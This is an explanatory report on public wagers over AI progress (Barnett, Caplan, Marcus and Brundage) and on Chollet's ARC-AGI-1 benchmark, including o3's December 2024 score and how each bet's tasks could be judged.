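Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, without waiting for two events to happen. One of the winners reported that both had paid him. GPT-4 had averaged 86.4% on MMLU by March, but the bet required more than 80% in each of 57 subjects, and Barnett doubted that GPT-4 had achieved that. On the prediction-market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he explained that his timelines had been too long and that, based on past trends, he expected to lose unless progress slowed a lot. He conceded to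 settle the matter.

This bet tested the pace of progress, not understanding. A company could have brought about one of the events just by spending enough money, and someone who thought that language models only match patterns could have taken either side. Barnett saw a huge gap between good benchmark scores and AI that reshapes the economy. After the concession, his median date for AI that would radically transform human life was 2047, down from about 2070, but he still rejected the short timelines he had bet against.

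The small number of takers also did not show that people with short timelines lacked conviction. At three to one, Helm-Burger needed to be more than 75% sure that two of the events would happen by 2030. Someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance could reasonably have refused, unless they thought these events were much easier to achieve. Barnett replied to such objections that the events fell well short of AGI.

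### Caplan and Barnett on exams

By January 2023, Barnett was betting on AI instead of against it. He bet against Bryan Caplan, a George Mason University economist who had won all twenty of his settled bets, according to his posts on Econlib. ChatGPT had just gotten a D on Caplan's fall 2022 labor economics midterm. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan estimated that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised, and doubted that AI was an exception.

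The bet is for $500, which Barnett paid in advance. By January 30, 2029, Caplan has to give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice and grade its answers as he would a student's. The AI gets one attempt at each midterm, and Barnett wins if it earns at least an A-minus on five. If Barnett thinks an exam or its grading was unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can replace the exam with an older one.

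About three months later, GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. It scored 73 out of 100, which would have placed it fourth in the class, and an A required only 60. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would not have been surprised by a C that year and a B in three years. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. He first suspected that GPT-4 had trained on his blog's discussion of the exam, but knowledgeable friends assured him that it had no new training data.

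To be safer, he gave GPT-4 an exam from a course he had never taught before. It scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, published in April 2023, he called GPT-4 "the real deal".

GPT-4's marks on individual questions are mixed evidence on whether it was mostly recalling what it had read. Its marks on the first exam fit that explanation. It got full marks only on two questions about what the economists Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg had argued, and 3 out of 10 on whether licensing car mechanics raises their wages, which needs basic supply and demand. But on the new exam, its only perfect answer was a calculation of the population above which pandemic measures stop being worthwhile, if they save 800,000 life-years and cost everyone 1% of a year's quality of life. The answer is 800,000 / 0.01, or 80 million.

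Caplan's grading is open to dispute. He took five points off an answer about universal basic income, partly because it did not say that the point of an experiment would be to convince supporters that the policy was misguided. One reader complained that he was punishing GPT-4 for disagreeing with his politics. That is a problem of construct validity, but it probably lowered GPT-4's score. Barnett also gave the first exam an A when he graded it in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*.

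The choice of exam mattered much more. In *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, an economics teacher at the University of Rochester reports that GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90 on questions from his second-year course. Caplan's results show that GPT-4 could do well on his exams, not that it could do undergraduate economics in general.

Caplan did not concede. He thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, and noted that inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to pay. If an AI has a chance p of getting an A on each exam, and the results are independent, it gets at least five out of six with probability 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶. For p = 0.9 this is about 89%, so Caplan's estimate implies that he expected the AI to get an A on roughly nine exams out of ten. In early 2025 the prediction-market page still listed his bet as open, with a 7% chance that he would win.

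### Why some bets could be settled

The two bets that ended in a concession each set out a list of tasks, a threshold for success, and a deadline in advance. Those terms alone did not prevent disputes in Alexander's bet. In September 2022, people argued over whether a blurry object was a bell, and a judge other than Alexander had to settle the argument. The final result was easy to accept largely because GPT-4o's pictures left little to argue about. Barnett conceded when he expected to lose clearly, and said that winning on a technicality would not have been very interesting. Caplan grades his own exams, but the two A's he gave GPT-4 are easier to trust because they went against his own interest.

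The argument about compositionality has no such terms. Marcus and his critics have not agreed on a set of new descriptions, how many a model must draw correctly, or how to tell a drawing mistake from a misunderstanding. Agreeing on terms is hard even for people who want to bet. Barnett found that his own terms contained mistakes, such as a careless adjustment for inflation, and that the benchmarks he had chosen were much weaker than he thought. Some tasks in Marcus's own wagers are even harder to judge.

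Some newer bets avoid the problem by using economic statistics. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), William MacAskill and two others win $240,000 if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Otherwise, Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win $60,000. Caplan has a similar bet, running to 2044, with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* explains that Caplan must still try to count "weird" production that official figures might miss, such as things AIs build in outer space. Growth figures are easier to agree on than pictures of foxes, but they are a poor test of ability, because an economy can grow slowly for many reasons even if AI systems can do most of the work.

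## How do AI systems stand on Gary Marcus's ten tasks for 2027?

In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI systems would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. In September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. But he did not describe any attempts, and the evidence on one task, turning mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, has become much stronger since then.

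### From a TV challenge to a bet

Marcus proposed the oldest of these tests in 2014. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman had just made the news for fooling judges in a Turing test contest, largely by joking and changing the subject. Asked how many legs a millipede has, it answered, "Just two, but Chernobyl mutants may have them up to five." Marcus later recalled in Scientific American that he had used a New Yorker blog post to suggest a different goal, building a program that could watch any TV show or YouTube video and answer questions about it. Vice quotes him as wanting to use films or books "that haven't already been summarized on the web", so he was already trying to prevent contamination.

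Marcus returned to films and novels in 2022, when he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not exist by 2029. Musk had tweeted that it probably would. Marcus and Ernest Davis chose five tasks to decide the bet: answering questions about films, answering questions about novels, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk would win if AI could do three of them. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the offer and other people raised the total to $500,000, but Musk had not replied when Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) published *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* in Fortune.

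In April 2024, Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered him another bet and told him in an open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, that an investor had proposed raising the stake to $10 million. In August 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, and Marcus again offered a million dollars. Musk answered neither million-dollar offer, according to Marcus's post *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026).

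### The terms

Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress, did accept a bet. He and Marcus published the terms on December 30, 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Four of the tasks come from the 2022 list. They left out cooking and all other tasks that need a robot because they did not want the result to depend on unpredictable hardware advances, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

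They describe four tasks as what one might expect of ordinary adults, two as needing expert ability, and four as pushing the limits of the most proficient people. In the order of their list, that gives these levels:

| What AI must be able to do | Level |
|---|---|
| Follow a new mainstream film without reading reviews, know when to laugh, answer questions about it, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | Ordinary adult |
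| Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions about them, including what the text only implies | Ordinary adult |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of New York Times length and quality, without obvious inventions | Ordinary adult |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
| Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | Expert |
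| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, or by talking with a non-expert | Expert |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and nonfiction, with little or no human involvement | Elite |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human involvement | Elite |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement | Elite |
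| Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Elite |

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage would normally need about a 91% chance of winning to break even (20,000 / 22,000). But both men have promised to donate their own amount whoever wins, so the result mostly decides who picks the charities. They also warn readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds.

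A panel of judges, whom both men must approve, will decide the bet. The judges may consult anyone and take months. They must judge whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

The judges can also count a task as achieved if nobody has attempted it, perhaps because there is no money in it, but they think AI could do it within the budget. It is therefore important to separate tasks that AI has failed from tasks that nobody has tried under the bet's terms. A chatbot's mistake in an ordinary conversation is not a failure under those terms, since the user spent only a few cents and didn't prepare for weeks. But if many models keep making the same mistake, AI would probably do badly in a proper trial too.

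Marcus does not make this distinction in his counts. On September 2, 2026, he put the number of solved tasks at "approximately zero". The next day, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of them, and that he would like to see whether OpenAI's new model could make progress. Neither post describes a trial of any of the ten tasks.

### Films and novels

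Reading a novel and reliably answering questions about it is probably the easiest of the tasks. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, judged that Marcus had been right to predict that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, but that AI could "perhaps" pass this one. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to do it before 2030. These are opinions, not test results. To test the task properly, judges would need to use novels published after the model's training data ended, keep the model away from reviews, and give the same questions to human readers, since people misremember plots too.

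Films are harder to test. A model could answer most questions about the plot by reading the subtitles, so some questions would have to depend on the pictures, such as who silently pocketed a key. "Know when to laugh" also needs a standard, because people in the same audience laugh at different things. The judges could record when an audience laughs, ask the model to mark the funny moments, and check whether it agrees with the audience about as well as another viewer would. The test would need to use whole films, since the model has to connect a twist at the end with things it saw two hours earlier.

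### Obituaries and legal briefs

The obituary and brief tasks both test whether a model can write well without making things up. In his September 2 post, Marcus put this first among the things people can usually do and machines still struggle with. He gave no error rate, and the terms set no required number of obituaries or briefs.

Whether a model passes could easily depend on how many briefs the judges ask for. Suppose a model invents one in every thousand cases it cites, and a typical brief cites 40. The chance that one brief contains no invented case is 0.999⁴⁰, or 96%, but the chance that twenty briefs contain none is only 45%. Anyone can easily check the citations by looking them up. To decide whether a brief is persuasive, the judges would do better to mix AI briefs with lawyers' briefs and ask experienced lawyers to grade them without knowing which is which.

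The obituary task seems out of place among the tasks for ordinary adults, because most adults could not write an obituary that the New York Times would print. Marcus and Brundage added that standard later as a clarification.

### New video games

People have tested AI on games much more than on most of the other tasks, and the results are mixed. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI forecasting, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, a newer Claude model, Fable, finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which may be close to what a ten-year-old would need. But both games are decades old and have many guides written about them, so neither was new to the models in the sense the bet requires.

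AI agents did worse at Slay the Spire, a card game with rising difficulty levels. Using software built specially for the game, they won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. Planned Obsolescence considers this well below what a top player would achieve after 50 hours. The bet only requires the basics, so six wins might be enough for this game. But the specially built software makes the result weaker evidence about "almost any" game.

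In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* introduced a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems improve with experience, and concluded that they struggle to do so. But in September, GPT-6 Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games with unexplained rules. These results suggest that AI can quickly learn some unfamiliar games, but not yet almost all of them. The judges could settle this by picking several commercial games on release day and giving the model and some ordinary players the same few hours with each.

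### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians write proofs for each other and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, they might write 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). In Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, the author first has to define "even", for example by saying that n is even if n = 2k for some whole number k. The author then states the theorem, gives a + b as the value of k for the sum, and names the rule of algebra that justifies the equation. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions and from theorems already proved, a process called formal verification. Most authors build on Mathlib, a shared library with over two million lines of formal mathematics.

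Long proofs need a plan, which Lean users call a blueprint. It lists every statement the proof needs and shows how they depend on each other, so that people can work on them separately. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich describes software engineers volunteering a few hours at weekends to fill in pieces of one such project, on the prime number theorem.

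The kernel cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended, so someone who understands the mathematics has to read the definitions and the statement. For example, if someone accidentally defined "even" so that every whole number counted, Lean would accept a worthless proof that any sum is even.

Marcus and Brundage's original wording covered "arbitrary" proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, he and Davis, who had framed the task, agreed on a narrower version. The AI must correctly convert all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas of mathematics. The papers may use only theorems and definitions that formal libraries already contain, or that the AI can build up from those libraries by reading a limited number of extra pages, though the terms do not yet say how many.

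Converting all twenty papers correctly is hard. If an AI converts each paper correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it passes with probability p²⁰. At 90% per paper, it would pass only 12% of the time, and it would need about 97% per paper to have an even chance. But the AI can keep rewriting a faulty proof until the kernel accepts it, so any remaining errors are most likely to be in the statements.

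In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had found a new result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, and had written it up as a paper. Claude and an Anthropic employee, Eric Easley, then produced a Lean version, which passed a standard validation tool. In September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The company had written it out fully in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

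On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeta function, and it implies that prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct.

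*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) explains that their checks followed four questions the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the release. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which is part of Mathlib. Dozens of people reported that the code compiled without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement. To guard against a bug in Lean's kernel, the communities also ran several other proof checkers, including some that outsiders had written in different programming languages. A woman who says she is a physics graduate student claimed that the code did not prove the hypothesis, and some AI skeptics spread her claim. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) reports that experts think the proof has held up.

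None of this meets the terms of the bet. Alpöge and Claude formalized a new argument, whereas the bet requires twenty existing ones from different fields. People had already written the formal statement of the hypothesis, in a project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, so the Riemann proof did not test whether Claude can translate a theorem's statement correctly, which the kernel cannot check. Still, producing 17 million valid lines is much more work than formalizing an ordinary paper whose background is already in Mathlib. Of the ten tasks, AI seems most likely to pass this one if someone runs the trial. Marcus and Brundage would first have to choose the papers and set the reading limit.

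### Scientific discoveries

The Riemann proof is also the best evidence on the discovery task, but for this task human involvement weakens it. On November 22, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". Without mentioning the bet, he argued that current AI could not have done it alone, because Alpöge had guided the work for months.

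Alpöge's own account gives Claude more credit, though it confirms that he did a lot. He started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement in a simpler setting using a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he replaced this technique with a series of linked transformations and that Claude determined how many the proof needed (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*). In a passage quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that he guided the two of them to the right situation and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He also admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. This is probably more human involvement than "little or no" allows, even if Claude did most of the technical work.

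Results that OpenAI released in October come closer on this point. Torres, citing Quanta Magazine, reports that the company published 377 results, most from a single prompt. Mowshowitz writes in his weekly newsletter that they included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics and took an average of about three hours of computing per question. With so little human guidance, it is harder to credit a person for the ideas, but solving many separate problems does not by itself shift a paradigm.

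Mathematicians disagree about how much the Riemann proof adds to their subject. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects their reactions. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about asking why something is true and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". James Maynard, who won the Fields Medal, said the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understand it.

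Marcus objected that the proof was 250,000 pages long and had not yet introduced any new techniques that he had heard of. Alpöge admitted the next day that he had inflated the page count as a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mowshowitz reports that within a week of the release, Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Lean code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The shorter proof should make it easier to find out whether the methods are new, but two days after the release it was too early to tell.

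The judges would also have to decide whether mathematics counts as science, since there is no Nobel Prize for it. The bet's term "Nobel-caliber" leaves room for a mathematical result of similar importance. A discovery in biology or physics would avoid this problem, but an AI working with little human help would usually need someone to run its experiments.

### Bug-free code

The Lean files do not meet the code task, even though they are code and far longer than 10,000 lines, because Claude and Alpöge had an exact formal statement to prove and a kernel that rejected every invalid step. Someone who asks for a booking system in ordinary English provides neither. The AI has to work out what the person wants, including things they forgot to mention, and an error in handling February 29, for example, may go unnoticed until a customer tries to book that date.

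Porting an existing program, for example to another programming language, would not count either, however long the result. The bet requires the AI to start from a natural-language description or a conversation with a non-expert, and it excludes gluing together code from existing libraries. In a port, the old program already determines almost everything the new one should do, and developers can find most mistakes by running both on the same inputs and comparing the outputs.

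Individual users now build large programs this way. In the same newsletter that reported the shortened proof, Mowshowitz describes someone who made software over two months with a Claude subscription and 70 hours of screen time. Fable estimated that the work would previously have taken at least 7,000 hours. The example suggests that length is no longer the obstacle, although the estimate came from the model. It does not show that the software is free of bugs, or that someone without the user's skills could have made it.

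Professional programs of that length usually contain some bugs, so "bug-free", read literally, is stricter than the expert level Marcus and Brundage give this task. Testing can also rarely show that a program has no bugs. The judges could instead hire experienced programmers to write programs from the same descriptions, have testers look for bugs in all the programs without knowing who wrote them, and check whether the AI's programs have fewer.

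### Books and screenplays

The evidence so far counts against AI on the two writing tasks, though opinions differ by model. Planned Obsolescence noted in August that AI agents still wrote poorly, and in November Mowshowitz called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. He also quoted people who admire the writing of Gemini Neon, a new Google model.

The journalist Kelsey Piper has tried a more careful test, which Mowshowitz describes. She chose an obscure detective novel that models could not reproduce when pushed, gave them the lead-up to a scene, and told them to predict what came next. She found that they write better when asked to predict than when asked to write, because asking them to write brings out their mannerisms. This suggests that the usual prompts may understate what models can do. Piper still says that it is very hard to get them to write good prose, and her test asked for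 one scene that continued a human author's plot, which is much less than a book.

None of these people gave a model the bet's full budget and asked for a whole book. A system could write a hundred drafts, have other models criticize them, and submit the best. That might not help much if the models share the same bad taste, but it would be a fairer trial than reading what a chatbot produces in one attempt. The judges could send the book and those of recent Pulitzer finalists to former Pulitzer jurors, without saying who wrote which.

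For screenplays, the nearest evidence in Planned Obsolescence is about making films. As of August, Planned Obsolescence had found no convincing example of AI turning a one-paragraph prompt into a four-minute video with two characters and a somewhat coherent plot. But the bet only requires a script, and a model could write a good one without being able to film it, so the weak videos are weak evidence about this task.

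### Is eight out of ten too strict?

Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, the "G" in AGI. They did not say that seven would show its absence, and the bet should not be read that way. Only six of the tasks are below the elite level, so eight successes would have to include at least two elite tasks. Ordinary adults would fail all four elite tasks, and hardly anyone could do eight of the ten. A Pulitzer-winning novelist would probably fail the code and proof tasks, but nobody would conclude that the novelist lacks general intelligence. A reader who commented under the bet made a similar objection and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

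The strictness helps rule out narrow systems. Such a system might pass a few easy tasks by some unexpected shortcut, but it seems unlikely to pass eight tasks this different. A win for Brundage would therefore be much stronger evidence about general intelligence than a win for Marcus would be.

The 2022 offer to Musk was easier in this respect. The tasks involving films, novels and code would have been enough to win, and none of those is an elite task. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030, but only a 17% chance that Brundage would win. This suggests that the standard matters a lot, although the two extra years explain some of the gap. Brundage was more optimistic, predicting in 2025 that something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" would exist by the end of 2027.

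The proof task may be the least elite of the four. Volunteers contribute to formal proofs at weekends, and the work takes patience and precision more than brilliance, although few people could handle twenty papers from different fields. If the judges accepted the proofs and all six of the easier tasks, Brundage would have seven. He would still need a prize-worthy book or screenplay, or a major discovery, and each depends heavily on the judges' opinion of its quality.

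## What was ARC-AGI-1, and what did o3's score in December 2024 show?

In 2019, François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google who had created the deep learning library Keras, made ARC-AGI-1, a set of 1,000 small puzzles. People can solve most of them without practice, whereas hardly any adult could do most of the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet. Language models did badly on the puzzles for five years. Then, in December 2024, an unreleased version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved about three quarters of a hidden set. Chollet accepted that it could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not.

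### Skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that a machine's skill at a task is poor evidence of its intelligence. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and the ability they used to learn it would also let them learn many other things. But a chess program's developers can write their own knowledge into it or train it on millions of games. Chollet says that developers with unlimited prior knowledge or training data can give a program any level of skill. That skill is then weak evidence of how the program would handle a task nobody had prepared it for.

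He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, with more valuable tasks counting for more. Priors are the relevant information the system has at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Chollet measures both relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at equally difficult tasks. If priors and experience add up to 0.3 for one and 0.9 for the other, the first gets three times the credit.

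Generalization difficulty is how much of that program is still missing once you have the initial system and the shortest program that fits the training examples. Chollet illustrates this with points on a line, where −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both but mislabels a third point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores the examples and gives each new point the label of the nearest one gets it right. If the shortest rule that fits the examples also works on every new case, the difficulty is zero, and the task adds nothing to the system's intelligence however well the system performs.

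Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for every task. Chollet's puzzles control for them only roughly. Each puzzle comes with only a few examples, which limits the solver's experience, and Chollet lists the prior knowledge a solver needs. The score is just the percentage of puzzles solved.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people call intelligence comes down to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that this efficiency is one sign of intelligence. Chollet himself offers his definition only as a useful guide for research and says that others may be valid too.

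### How the puzzles work

Chollet called his collection of puzzles the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. It is now called ARC-AGI-1 to distinguish it from later versions. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell is one of ten colors. The solver has two tries (three under the original rules) to get the size of the answer and every cell right.

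The puzzles are meant to require only "core knowledge", which some developmental psychologists think people are born with. Chollet groups it under four headings:

- **Objects:** connected cells, or cells of one color, can form a single thing, which still exists when something partly hides it and can affect another thing by touching it.
- **Goals:** some grids are easier to understand as the start and end of a purposeful process, such as a line that turns at obstacles to reach a target.
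- **Numbers:** the solver may have to count, compare, sort, add or subtract small quantities, up to about ten.
- **Geometry:** the rules use lines, symmetry, rotation, changes of size, and the difference between inside and outside.

Chollet left out language, arrows and pictures of real objects because people have to learn about them. He wanted to test fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new problems, rather than stored knowledge and practiced skills.

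Here is a very small puzzle of this kind, in which R is a red cell, B is a blue cell and a dot is an empty one:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | `R . . . B` | `. . . R B` |
| Example 2 | `B . . R R .` | `B R R . . .` |
| Test | `R R . . . . B` | ? |

The first example fits the rule "move red three cells to the right", but the second doesn't, because red moves two cells to the left. In both, red moves toward blue until they touch. The second example also shows that two adjacent red cells move together as one object, so the answer is `. . . . R R B`. Chollet's paper includes a larger puzzle based on the same idea. A person sees colors, but a language model usually gets the grid as text, with a number for each color, so the first input might be 2 0 0 0 1.

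### Five years of low scores

GPT-3 scored 0%. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 913 teams competed in the first public contest, held in 2020, and the winner scored about 20%. The winning program used no language model. It tried combinations of simple, hand-coded grid operations until one turned every example input into the right output. No entry based on deep learning scored above 1%.

The best contest score was still only 33% at the end of 2023. Language models did little better than before when researchers simply gave them the puzzles as text. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that the best results in several such studies were around 10–12% on selected puzzles.

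*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods that raised scores that year. One combined a language model with program search. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the examples, and had the model correct the most promising ones. In the other, test-time training, the software makes altered copies of a puzzle's examples, briefly trains the model on them, and then asks for the answer. It starts again from the original model for the next puzzle.

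These scores come from three sets of puzzles. Chollet published 400 for evaluation. Another 100 are semi-private, meaning they are unpublished but outside companies' models receive them during scoring. The last 100 are fully private, and contest programs must solve them without internet access.

| System | Year | Score | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% | Public |
| Contest winner, program search | 2020 | 20% | Private |
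| Best contest entry | 2023 | 33% | Private |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | Semi-private |
| o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model | 2024 | 18% | Semi-private |
| GPT-4o writing programs (Greenblatt) | 2024 | 43% | Semi-private |
| Contest winner, test-time training | 2024 | 53.5% | Private |
| o3 preview, less computing | 2024 | 75.7% | Semi-private |
| o3 preview, more computing | 2024 | 87.5% | Semi-private |

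Small differences in the table mean little, because the sets may not be equally hard and two of them contain only 100 puzzles. But GPT-4o scored 5% and o3 scored 75.7% on the same puzzles, and that gap is too large to be due to chance.

### The o3 result

Chollet runs the contests with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, through a foundation called ARC Prize. The foundation tested o3 at two levels of computing chosen by OpenAI and announced the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). At the lower level, o3 produced 6 samples, or attempts, for each puzzle. At the higher level it produced 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computing. On the 400 public puzzles, o3 scored 82.8% at the lower level and 91.5% at the higher.

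OpenAI had not put the model on sale, so ARC Prize had to estimate its cost, and it changed the estimate twice. It first estimated $6,677 for the smaller run on the public puzzles, or about $17 per puzzle. The programmer Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, multiplied the $6,677 by 172 and got roughly $1.15 million for the larger run. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model, which was about ten times higher. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that Knoop called this a closer comparison because of the amount of computing used.

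In December 2025, ARC Prize changed the price again, to $80 per million tokens. At that price, the two runs on the semi-private puzzles cost about $26 and $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. The lower-scoring run qualified for ARC Prize's public leaderboard because it cost less than $10,000. At the o1-pro price, the 33.5 million tokens it used on the semi-private puzzles alone would have cost about $20,000, so whether o3 stayed within the limit depends on which price is right.

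How o3 compares with people depends on who is tested. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. But *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) found that online workers solved an average of 60.2% of the public evaluation puzzles within two tries and 64.2% within three. The o3 preview did much better than the average worker on the same 400 puzzles, even at its lower setting.

These averages probably understate what people can do. The workers got $10 for taking part and a possible bonus of $1, and about a quarter of those given evaluation puzzles did not finish. LeGris and colleagues calculated that the three-try average would be 55.9% if workers had failed every puzzle they skipped, and 68.9% if they had solved them all. Of the puzzles, 98.8% were solved by at least one of the roughly ten workers who tried them. This shows that people can solve nearly all the puzzles, but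 no single person achieved that score.

Even with 1,024 samples, o3 failed about 9% of the public puzzles, or roughly 34. ARC Prize described the failed puzzles as straightforward for humans and published examples. In one that Willison describes, the solver has to draw a line between single blue squares and turn any rectangle the line crosses blue. These failures are evidence that o3 did not solve the puzzles the way people do, since a person who found the others easy would probably solve these too, but they do not show that o3 solved the others by recalling answers.

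### What Chollet had said

In a February 2024 post quoted by Willison, Chollet wrote that language models "work via memorization and interpolation". He used "interpolation" to mean filling in between examples the model has already seen. He thought this was useful for known tasks, but not enough for new ones.

In a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Chollet distinguished between two things people call reasoning. One is finding a stored solution method and putting new values into it, which he thought was enough for school mathematics benchmarks like GSM8K. The other is building a new method from pieces of old ones, which he thought language models could not do to any useful extent. When asked whether the biggest model would reach 80% on ARC within a year, he said he was "pretty skeptical".

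Chollet also said that to change his mind, he would need to see many cases of a model adapting on the spot to a task that was truly new relative to its training data. A high ARC score would not be enough by itself, because a model trained on millions of similar puzzles could still be relying on memory. This was a much better position for a skeptic than Morgenstern's answer about Winograd schemas, because Chollet accepted that a pass could count against him and said in advance what kind of pass would not.

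About six months later, the o3 preview passed 80% on the public puzzles at both levels of computing, and on the semi-private ones only at the higher level. In his announcement, Chollet called it "a genuine breakthrough" and said that o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". He wrote that people would have to update their intuitions about what AI could do.

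But he did not think o3 was AGI, since it still failed some very easy tasks. He expected it to score below 30% on the benchmark's next version, ARC-AGI-2, and thought a smart person could score above 95%. He proposed instead that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

He still held that scale alone was not enough. He argued that GPT-4 could not have achieved the same results with more computing power, and that o3 had overcome a basic limitation of language models by using the test itself to recombine what it had already learned. According to The Decoder, in 2025 he pointed to GPT-4.5, a much larger model whose ARC score had barely improved.

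Whether o3 did what Chollet had said language models could not depends on what counts as a language model. His claim holds if the term covers only models that answer directly from what they learned in training, as most did in early 2024, because GPT-4o scored 5%. But he was wrong if it includes models that OpenAI has trained to reason at length before answering. He had already made this distinction in the June interview, when he praised test-time training and said that the leading model using it would get only 1–2% without it. When Patel said that people who believed in scaling expected to add something like this fairly easily, Chollet answered, "It's not a straightforward thing. It is everything." He seems to have been right that it mattered but too pessimistic about how soon it would work.

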